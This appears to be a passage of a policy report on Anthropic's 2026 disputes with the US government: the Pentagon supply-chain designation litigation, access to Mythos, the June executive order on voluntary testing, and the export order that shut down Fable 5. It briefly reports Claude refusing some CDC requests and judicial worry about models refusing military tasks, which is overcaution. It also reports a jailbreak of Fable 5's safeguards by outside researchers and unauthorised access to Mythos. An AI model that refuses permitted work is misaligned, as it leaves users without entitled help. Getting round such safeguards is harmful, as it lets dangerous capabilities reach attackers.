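The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic from the start. On 11 March, Anthropic asked it to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case proceeded. Three judges refused on 8 April, in an order that The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces. They decided that the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" was outweighed by the concern that a suspension would have judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict. They did, however, bring the hearing forward to May.

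They also asked the parties to address whether Anthropic can affect its models "before or after" it delivers them or their updates. The law firm Jones Walker pointed out at the time that Lin had already found, on unrebutted evidence, that Anthropic could not reach a deployed model. The firm wrote that if the appeals court read the evidence the same way, the technical case for this designation would fail too. The firm overlooked the word "before", on which much of the eventual ruling depended.

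At the argument on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, said she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", as quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

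The judges split the same way on 25 September in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote for himself and Rao, and Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length.

Katsas began with the definition in section 4713, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. He wrote that the judges did not question Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition concerns the company's actions and requires no bad motive. Anthropic pointed out that it has no remote off switch. Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

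This argument is better than the one in Michael's memo because it doesn't depend on anyone at Anthropic tampering with the model or wishing the military harm. A model could fail soldiers because its training makes it refuse a task. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of an overly constrained model shutting down during an operation. In a milder incident in 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem, and Lin gave the incident little weight because the agency had not been using the special government version.

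The two courts differed most over what testing can achieve. Lin relied on the Pentagon's own tests, which include prompts that mimic the intended uses, and on its power to reject a new version. The government never showed that these safeguards would fail to catch a problem. The D.C. Circuit did not require it to, holding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk and that the secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of a new technology.

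The majority also deferred to Hegseth on whether milder measures would suffice. It said he could make a "clean break" instead of accepting the delay and uncertainty of examining every contractor's possible uses of Claude. Lin had found no sign in the section 3252 file that anyone had considered an alternative. The practical concern is fair, since Claude was part of many contractors' products and the Pentagon could not remove it simply by ending its own contract. But the same reasoning would justify completely excluding almost any widely used product.

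The Pentagon had claimed urgency and acted before giving Anthropic notice. Anthropic (2026) said in its brief to the court that it did not receive the written determination of 3 March until 19 March. The majority held that any error was harmless because Anthropic later had a chance to respond and Hegseth refused on 3 June to change his mind. It reasoned that the company had "already mounted a failed challenge" and so could no longer show that an earlier one would have helped. The majority also found that the need for speed made it constitutional to act before giving notice. This part of the ruling should worry other suppliers, because an agency can make up for a missing hearing by holding one after the exclusion and rejecting whatever the company says.

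The majority agreed with Lin that Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety is protected speech. But it found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term that officials "deemed essential", not for supporting AI regulation.

Henderson's dissent focused on the meaning of "manipulate". The statute lists the word alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she argued that a general word in that list should also mean something deceptive and subversive. She did not think Congress had meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

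Her warning is hard to dismiss, because every developer shapes its models through training and so "manipulates" them on the majority's reading. OpenAI kept full discretion over the safeguards in its own classified contract, which gives it at least as much influence over how its models behave there. If the definition covers all suppliers, the main difference between a trusted one and an excluded one is the secretary's opinion of it, which the court was reluctant to examine. In the majority's favour, Congress chose broader words in 2018 than in section 3252, and "any person" is difficult to read as meaning only an enemy.

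Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's words describe different threats. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, had defended the Pentagon's position after Lin's decision, writing that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical technology "reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, so he and Anthropic disagree mainly about what the government may do after the company declines.

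### What Anthropic can still sell

The two rulings can both stand because they concern separate designations made under different statutory definitions. The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, which is narrower, but that her decision did not control a case that Congress had reserved for the D.C. Circuit. The statutes do not fully explain the opposite results, because the courts also disagreed about why Hegseth acted and whether he had time to hear Anthropic first, even though they were considering the same officials in the same week. A higher court may have to choose between the two accounts.

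Lin's ruling allows civilian agencies to buy Claude again. It also allows companies that work for the military to use Claude in their non-military work, which Hegseth's post had forbidden. Most large customers cared mainly about this second change.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling keeps Anthropic out of the Pentagon's systems and supply chain. Contractors cannot use Claude on defence contracts while the label stands, as the government technology site MeriTalk explained after the April order.

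In practice the exclusion was looser, at least in the spring. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* said in April that the administration was reportedly letting government employees and contractors keep using Claude, in line with Lin's injunction. Lin's August order also mentions news reports that the NSA, a Pentagon agency, had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model. Both accounts predate the September ruling, which gave the Pentagon a firmer legal basis for enforcing the label.

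Anthropic's civilian sales are also at some risk. A civilian agency that wanted to exclude the company under section 4713 could now rely on the D.C. Circuit's broad definition. Lin's injunction protects Anthropic against retaliation for its speech, but it would be less useful against an agency that could cite a contract term Anthropic had refused.

### The appeals

The government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, but did not ask for an emergency suspension of the injunction. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's final judgment has since replaced the preliminary injunction, so the government would ordinarily have to appeal that judgment to overturn her ruling. Bot Mutiny cites a WIRED report that both rulings could face years of appeals.

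After the September defeat, Anthropic told Reuters that it respectfully disagreed and was considering its options. On 13 October it asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that they would probably agree. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in favour of the executive. Those cases show that the full court is willing to do this, but not how often it refuses such requests.

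### Who supported Anthropic in court

People and organisations outside a case can file friend-of-the-court briefs, which offer the judges arguments or information. The D.C. Circuit's opinion lists fifteen supporting Anthropic and one, Thayer's, supporting the Pentagon. Anthropic's supporters came from across the political spectrum and included the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, Catholic theologians, 149 former judges, former service secretaries, retired senior officers, and Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary.

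Industry responded mostly through trade associations. TechNet, the Software & Information Industry Association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Information Technology Industry Council filed together in Washington. In the California case, trade associations described cancelled contracts, frozen partnerships and a "compliance crisis" among companies that had built Claude into products for the government. They also feared that the Pentagon could treat their members the same way without any findings or process. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) repeated the concern after the September ruling, which it said increased uncertainty for contractors.

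No AI developer filed in its own name in Washington, though employees of OpenAI and Google filed in a personal capacity. A company that sells to the Pentagon has an obvious reason to let its trade association object instead, since Hegseth had just shown what he might do to a supplier that criticised him.

Civil-liberties groups, including the free-speech group FIRE (2026), went further in a joint brief in California. They argued that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's design choices, including Claude's safeguards, as well as what the company says about them. If courts accepted this, a government order to remove a safeguard would raise a free-speech problem even if the developer had made no public statements. Lin did not need to go that far, because she could rule on Anthropic's public statements alone.

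Some of this support influenced the result in California. Lin quoted the trade associations on the damage to contractors, and cited AI workers' fear of speaking openly as evidence that the measures would deter debate. The briefs were less relevant in Washington, because the majority thought the case was about a contract term and a judgment of risk.

### What the lawsuits achieved

Anthropic got its first result in 17 days, when a preliminary injunction on 26 March stopped the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, the two measures that threatened the company most. By then, more than a hundred business customers had told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

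It is uncertain how much money the injunction saved Anthropic. Reuters reports Anthropic's claim that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but Lin's order describes the billions as a forecast for 2026 if the measures took full effect. The government cited the company's growing revenue and valuation as proof that it had suffered little. Lin replied that this growth came while her injunction was protecting the company. She is right that the growth is weak evidence of what the ban would have done, but it also makes a loss of billions under the injunction less likely.

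A lawsuit can also force officials to explain their decisions. The California case produced Michael's memo, his emails and the concession that Claude is no riskier than other models. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only through the litigation. A developer that doesn't challenge a government's decision may never find out how little evidence supports it.

Final decisions took much longer. Lin ruled after almost six months, and the D.C. Circuit after 200 days, despite expediting the case. AI companies release new models more often than that, and a rival that takes over a contract in the meantime has little reason to give it back. Even a win at the D.C. Circuit might have changed little. In the Hesai case, that court found that the Pentagon had broken the rules on notice but sent the matter back without cancelling the label.

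No court could undo all of Anthropic's losses. Lin could protect its right to compete for federal work, but she could not make the Pentagon want its models. Neither case limited what the government could do under other laws, such as the export controls the Commerce Department used in June to order Anthropic to cut off foreigners from its newest models.

Suing also carried a risk for other developers. Until September, nobody knew whether a supplier's open refusal of a contract term could count as a supply-chain risk under the 2018 Act. The only court that hears such challenges has now held that it can. Unless the full court or the Supreme Court reverses that ruling, the Pentagon can cite it in negotiations with any AI company.

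## Access to Mythos Preview and the voluntary testing rules, April to September 2026

On 7 April 2026, the day before the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance and in many cases worked out how to exploit them. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic feared what attackers could do with the model, so it gave access only to organisations that would use it to repair software.

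Anthropic called this programme Project Glasswing. Its twelve launch partners included Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised the participants up to $100 million of free use.

No law required any of this, but Anthropic said in its announcement that it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with the US government, and that governments had an "essential role" in assessing and reducing the risks. It did not say that officials helped choose who got the model, though Herrera and Nolan (2026) wrote in *The week that changed AI* that Anthropic consulted US security agencies about the 40 additional organisations.

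### The White House objects to new partners

At first the government approached Anthropic as a customer. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that some agencies wanted to join the programme and that the White House was negotiating terms. On 17 April Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) quotes a White House statement calling the meeting "productive and constructive".

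Less than two weeks later, the White House was opposing Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to the model, in addition to the initial 50 or so. The Wall Street Journal reported the opposition on 29 April, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), and an unnamed official confirmed it to Bloomberg. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, officials feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own work with the model, which the NSA was already using. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* reports that David Sacks and other officials believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors.

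Anthropic disputed the facts but not the government's right to object. In a statement printed in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), a spokesperson said "Compute is not a constraint" and described "collaborative conversations" with the government about adding more parties.

Outsiders could not check either side's claim about capacity. Anthropic had a commercial reason to deny a shortage, although The Next Web reported that the company was considering a new funding round partly to pay for running Mythos at scale. Even if officials were right, they were complaining as a customer who wanted priority, and customers can normally get guaranteed capacity by contract.

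There was more evidence for the worry about misuse. On the day Anthropic announced the programme, a small group in a private online forum gained unauthorised access to Mythos. Every new partner adds accounts that someone could steal or share. But the breach happened when the programme had the fewest partners, so it was as much a reason to improve security at existing partners as to refuse new ones.

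None of these accounts names a statute that would have let the White House stop the expansion. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* noted in May that Anthropic had not said whether it would challenge the administration's authority. Anthropic had good reasons not to, since it was already suing the Pentagon and the White House was drafting guidance that would help civilian agencies buy its models again. Its own warnings also weakened its position, because a company that calls a model too dangerous for general release cannot easily argue that the choice of recipients is a private commercial matter.

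### The approved list and the extra names

Some weeks later, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 further organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. This account comes from Herrera and Nolan, who spoke to more than half a dozen people on various sides. The approved expansion was larger than the one the White House had opposed in April. Anthropic may have satisfied officials about its capacity by then, or officials may have cared more about seeing the partners' names than about how many there were. Since Anthropic had submitted this list, officials could reasonably expect it to submit the next one, although no rule required it to.

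Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more organisations, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise. The company's public announcement on 2 June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), says that the programme was taking in about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, after weeks of "close collaboration" with partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government.

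The approved 111 and the reported 50 make 161, so the announced figure fits the longer list much better than the approved list. "Collaboration" also does not imply that the government agreed to every name. The company and the officials may simply have understood the list differently, since Anthropic said openly that it intended to keep expanding the programme, while officials may have thought they had approved a final list. It is unclear whether any of the extra organisations got the model before the government heard about them. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first, so some may not yet have had access when the company announced the expansion.

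The Post described one of the added names, which caused particular trouble, as a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Other news accounts identified the firm as SK Telecom, which replied that "there is no basis for considering our company to be linked with China". A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications firm, which the source did not name, and that Anthropic did so quickly. Officials have published no evidence for their suspicion, so the denial is as credible as the accusation. Anthropic's compliance shows that it did not want to fight over one customer, but does not show whether it shared the suspicion.

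The Post reported that the episode damaged the national security agencies' trust in Anthropic. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and the Commerce Department imposed them three days later. No written rule covered adding the names, so Anthropic had not broken one, but it also had no agreed standard to cite when officials accused it of going too far.

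### The May testing agreements

Meanwhile, the White House was working on rules for all developers. On 5 May CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements in August 2024, under the previous administration, and that CAISI had since renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities.

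NIST, the Commerce Department standards institute that CAISI belongs to, describes how the testing works in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards so testers can measure what the models themselves can do. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some tests can take place in classified settings. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

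The tests cover cybersecurity, biological risks and chemical weapons. The administration did not disclose the terms of the agreements or what it would do about a bad result, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. Officials were not blocking releases, but the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) said the reviews could affect how and when models reached the public.

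This kind of testing placed little burden on developers, who kept control of the release date and had experts look for dangers that their own staff might have missed. The industry resisted much more when officials discussed making review a formal step.

### Plans for stronger vetting

In early May the White House was considering an executive order that would create a working group of officials and technology executives to design a review process for new models. Axios, citing The New York Times, wrote that the options included a formal government review. Some officials preferred to give the government first access without the power to block a release. White House staff had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the early plans. The White House cyber office was also drafting a framework under which the Pentagon would test models before federal, state and local governments could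 use them. A White House official dismissed talk of possible orders as speculation.

Some in the administration publicly likened the planned system to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that must approve new drugs before companies can sell them. The draft that reached the president in late May was much weaker. It ruled out any mandatory licence and made early government access voluntary. It also did not specify what should happen if testers found a model dangerous, as The Daily Signal had predicted the day before the planned signing.

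Trump nevertheless called off the signing on 21 May, about three hours before the ceremony, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. Sources told Axios that Sacks, Elon Musk and Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had all spoken to him since the previous evening (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). According to Semafor's sources, the three men persuaded the White House to drop the order, with help from sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. PYMNTS reported that Musk publicly denied pressing for this. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* cites a less weighty explanation from Politico, that the leading chief executives could not attend and would have sent deputies.

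The industry was divided over the order. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that OpenAI supported it. Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that reviews would slow American developers while China caught up, and that a voluntary system would eventually become compulsory. An industry source raised narrower objections with Axios, asking why the Treasury should lead work on software flaws when CISA and NIST had the expertise. The same source wondered whether giving the US government a model for 90 days would stop a company from sharing it with allied countries that wanted to run their own safety tests.

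A 90-day review could have left a model out of date by the time it reached customers. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026) cites the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who pointed out that developers had recently released six models within three months. CAISI might not have had enough staff to examine several at once.

Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the order was worth having despite those drawbacks. Without it, they argued, the government would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms that officials set case by case. Anthropic's dealings with officials over its partner list support their argument. The two sides had no agreed procedure for adding partners, and their misunderstanding, if it was one, had serious consequences.

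### The executive order of 2 June

Trump signed the order in private twelve days after cancelling the ceremony. Both texts are public, so readers can compare them to measure what the intervening pressure achieved.

| Subject | May draft | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Government's early access to a model | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Commerce Department's part | Agencies consult the director of NIST | Agencies consult the Commerce secretary, through the director of NIST |
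| Who decides which models count | NSA director, using a classified threshold | Unchanged |
| Choice of early users | Developer and government together | Unchanged |
| Treasury's lead on software flaws | Yes | Unchanged |
| Ban on mandatory licensing | Yes | Unchanged, in the same words |

The other edits are stylistic, such as "United States" for "U.S." and a corrected paragraph number. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the result "practically the same document". He thought Sacks had prevailed on timing but lost the larger dispute.

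The cut from 90 days to 30 still matters a lot to a company that releases a model every few months, but it is less clear who secured it. Some in the industry had asked for 14 days, so 30 looks like a compromise, but Trump's dislike of regulation may have mattered more than any request. Those who wanted no order at all failed, as did those who objected to the Treasury's role.

The order covers models rather than companies, and selects them only by their capability in cyber operations. It does not mention biological or chemical risks, which CAISI also tests, or how much computing power a developer used. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development will qualify. The developer may then provide early access, subject to conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.

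Under the White House order, the government's 30 days come before the developer gives the model to the other "trusted partners" (the selected early users), not immediately before the public launch. The order doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model before everyone else, so the 30 days don't cap the total time a release can take. A developer could give the government 30 days, spend two months with trusted partners, and still comply with the order.

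The developer and the government are supposed to choose those partners together. In effect, the order put in writing what Anthropic and the administration had been doing informally with the Mythos list. It was signed on the day Anthropic announced its 150 new organisations, but it is unclear from either text whether the timing was a coincidence.

Another part of the order created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The Treasury had 30 days to set it up with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, in voluntary cooperation with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws so that participants do not duplicate work, confirms that reported flaws are real, and decides which repairs should come first. Anthropic had identified the same need. It wrote in its 2 June announcement that its partners had found more than 10,000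 high- or critical-severity flaws, and that checking, reporting and repairing them had become the bottleneck. Anthropic thus had something to gain from this part of the order, which might help explain why some developers supported it.

The order leaves three gaps that matter to a developer deciding whether to take part. It still does not specify what happens if the government finds a model dangerous. It creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company could not sue to make officials keep to 30 days. Its ban on mandatory licensing states only that "this section" does not authorise a licence, and another clause preserves all of agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later, when it required Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

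### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and a White House official said they finished by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). But Semafor's sources said these companies and Meta had not seen the framework's details before a briefing on 4 August. Both reports may be right if the companies saw an early draft but not the final text.

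Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies attended the briefing, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Nvidia, which makes most of the chips AI developers use, also took part. The participants discussed open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) cites three sources who said the administration did not plan to publish the framework and would give details only to participating companies.

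The order classifies the cyber tests and the threshold, but not the framework. Asked about this, an official told Axios that unclassified material was not necessarily something "we are going to broadcast" to everyone. The government has a good reason to keep the tests secret, since publishing them would help developers train models to pass them and might show attackers which skills the government fears most. That reason does not apply to the confidentiality rules or to how the government and a developer choose trusted partners.

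The secrecy also affects competition. Companies that know the rules can plan releases around them, while others must decide whether to join the system without having read its rules. Smaller developers raised this complaint in August, and Nolan (2026) reported critics' warning that the government might be deciding who gets a head start. The Cato Institute (2026) objected that outsiders would not learn the criteria, the names of the trusted partners or which companies had been invited.

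More than 25 organisations from the left and right then wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. Two advocacy groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, led the effort. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the August previews had mostly excluded smaller and open-source companies. The White House official had told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three largest developers, but this does not show that smaller companies were included, since Microsoft and Nvidia are also large.

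The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month the administration reached an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act. Despite the agreement, the administration later declined to produce key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

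CAISI also became less open. In June administration officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. In May the Commerce Department had presented the centre as the industry's main contact for testing. A developer that had built its relationship with the government around CAISI now also had to satisfy the White House and the NSA, which decides what the order covers.

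### The request about British testers

In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Britain set up the institute in 2023, and leading developers had voluntarily let it examine models before release. Politico reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

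An unnamed senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before companies shared the models with partners. The official gave the developers' nationality as a reason and said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

Anthropic appears to have complied. It had not given the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, and Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that it lacked access. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of US organisations, and that it was working with the government to expand access to domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. It declined to comment to Politico. It is not known whether OpenAI agreed, as the company declined to comment to Bloomberg. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately answered Reuters, whose report appeared in Deccan Chronicle's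 *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

The security reason is plausible. A model that finds flaws in widely used software will find them in American government systems, and each additional group with access slightly increases the chance of a leak before engineers can fix those flaws. But Britain runs much of the same software, so a delay leaves British systems exposed for longer. The institute's results could also help American engineers and the developers. With a delay, the developers lose a skilled outside check on a dangerous model shortly before its release.

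It is hard to tell whether this was a settled policy. The request follows the sequence in the June order, in which the US government sees a model before other trusted partners. However, the order says only that a developer may offer early access, and it does not mention foreign governments. According to Axios, it was unclear in August whether foreign governments could even qualify as trusted partners. Publishing the framework might have settled the matter. The industry source who asked in May about sharing models with allies had identified a real problem, which cutting the review to 30 days did not solve.

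### How voluntary the system is

Officials answer that the order forbids compulsory licensing and that companies decide when to release a model. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed that the order was "voluntary" but complained that it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the voluntary label a "continuing fiction" and warned that officials could use such open-ended orders to control other aspects of AI, including what models say. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) quotes both men. The Next Web also argued that secret tests, an undisclosed threshold and a 30-day preview amount to a gate that companies cannot publicly challenge.

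Sanders is right that the text would let a developer ignore the whole process. Thierer's case depends on the administration's actions outside the text. The administration held back Anthropic's expansion in April without citing a law, had one customer removed, and influenced which foreign testers could see a new model. OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 in June also followed a request.

The testing was more voluntary than the limits on access. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to government tests in 2024, long before these disputes, and testing gives a developer useful information with little downside. Limits on access take away customers or partners the developer has already chosen, and they are much harder to refuse when the government can turn to export controls. Frazier and Rozenshtein saw a danger in the joint choice of trusted partners, which lets officials favour some companies over others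 and leaves those outside the group less prepared for new attacks.

A developer could test the officials' answer by declining a request, releasing its model and seeing whether the government retaliated. None is known to have done so between April and September. The largest developers had reasons to cooperate anyway, since they had seen at least part of the rules and could help choose the partners. A smaller company would have to decide whether to cooperate without knowing what it would be expected to do under the framework.

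## The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order on voluntary testing. On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give foreigners access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers that evening.

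### The day of the order

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials that his company's researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Bessent, Wiles and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, then held an emergency meeting, according to Digital Today, a Korean outlet summarising a Politico report. Officials tried to reach Amodei, who took the call about an hour and a quarter later. Three calls followed.

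Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites an official who said the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without elaborating. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), which reprints a New York Times report, puts the call at 1:15 p.m. Anthropic's staff asked what the threat was, and the deadline passed with both models still running.

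At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He wrote that the company needed a licence to distribute the models "to all destinations worldwide" or to share them with people who were not US citizens, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not comply. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

### Why a ban on foreigners became a shutdown for everyone

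Lutnick had formally imposed a licence requirement rather than a ban, but Anthropic had no licence that evening. The deemed-export rule also treated a French engineer using Fable 5 in San Francisco the same as a user in Paris. As Herrera and Nolan explain, Anthropic could not verify the nationality of its users, let alone that of everyone whose software called its models automatically.

The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, pointed out that this might prevent some of the researchers needed to fix the problem from using the model. It was also unclear which staff the order covered. The New York Times reported that it included green-card holders, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the regulations' definition of a foreign person excludes them. The narrower definition would have exempted many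 people, but Anthropic would still have had to identify them.

Lutnick's letter left Anthropic free to serve Americans, so in principle it could have reopened the models to organisations that certified they had no foreign users. Few large companies could have certified this quickly. The shutdown also matched officials' 1 p.m. request to withdraw both models completely. Export law gives Commerce no obvious power over an American using an American product at home, but the licence requirement for foreigners led to Americans losing access too.

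Those who lost access included the UK's AI Security Institute, which was evaluating the models to help make them safer, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

### Anthropic's public statement

Anthropic published a statement the same evening saying it would comply. It had little choice, since keeping the models online while it disputed the order would have risked prosecution.

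Anthropic still disputed the facts. It wrote that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of one narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same. Before the launch, the US government, the British institute, private testers and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. Anthropic had also begun keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to help investigate attacks, a policy it said carried "real costs" with customers.

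Anthropic apologised to the affected customers for the disruption, although the government had caused it. The apology made commercial sense because businesses had lost a product without notice and might hesitate to depend on the next one. "You can't rely on something that could be switched off," Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote in a note quoted in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*.

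Anthropic called the order a "misunderstanding", assuming good faith and giving officials a way to reverse their decision without admitting to a grudge. Its statement did not mention the Pentagon dispute or raise the possibility of a lawsuit, whereas in February the company had promised within hours to fight any supply-chain-risk designation in court. But the softer approach also implied that officials had failed to grasp the evidence. David Sacks complained the next day about the company's "minimizing language".

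Anthropic also repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had made a similar argument in an essay earlier that month, which, as Rozenshtein notes, proposed third-party assessment and safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". This position let the company criticise the procedure while still supporting regulation, but it also meant that Anthropic could not easily argue that the government had no right to stop a release. The R Street Institute was less constrained. Its paper *The Fable Fiasco* called the directive the "mandatory preclearance regime" that Trump's June order had disclaimed.

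When asked about the order almost two weeks later, the company kept the same tone, saying it was "grateful to the administration for their ongoing partnership" in resolving the matter.

### What officials and Anthropic say happened

Sacks gave the fullest version of the government's case in a post on X on 13 June. *American Government Takes Down Claude*, by the AI newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the post at length. Sacks's account is second-hand, because he was no longer running AI policy and relied on conversations with people inside and outside the government. Most of the other claims come from unnamed officials and unnamed people close to Anthropic.

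| Point in dispute | Officials and Sacks | Anthropic and people close to it | Documents that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The launch | Anthropic released Fable 5 with a "lack of seriousness" | It told the government several times about the planned release and heard no objection | Anthropic's notices, any replies, and the government's test results |
| Warning before the order | Officials spent hours asking for cooperation and used export controls as a last resort | Nobody mentioned a national security threat before the 1 p.m. call | Phone records and messages from 11 and 12 June |
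| What the government asked for | Fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model; "Dario refused" | Take down both models within 90 minutes, with no details of the threat; Amodei was happy to discuss the concerns | Notes of the calls, and any written request before 5:21 p.m. |
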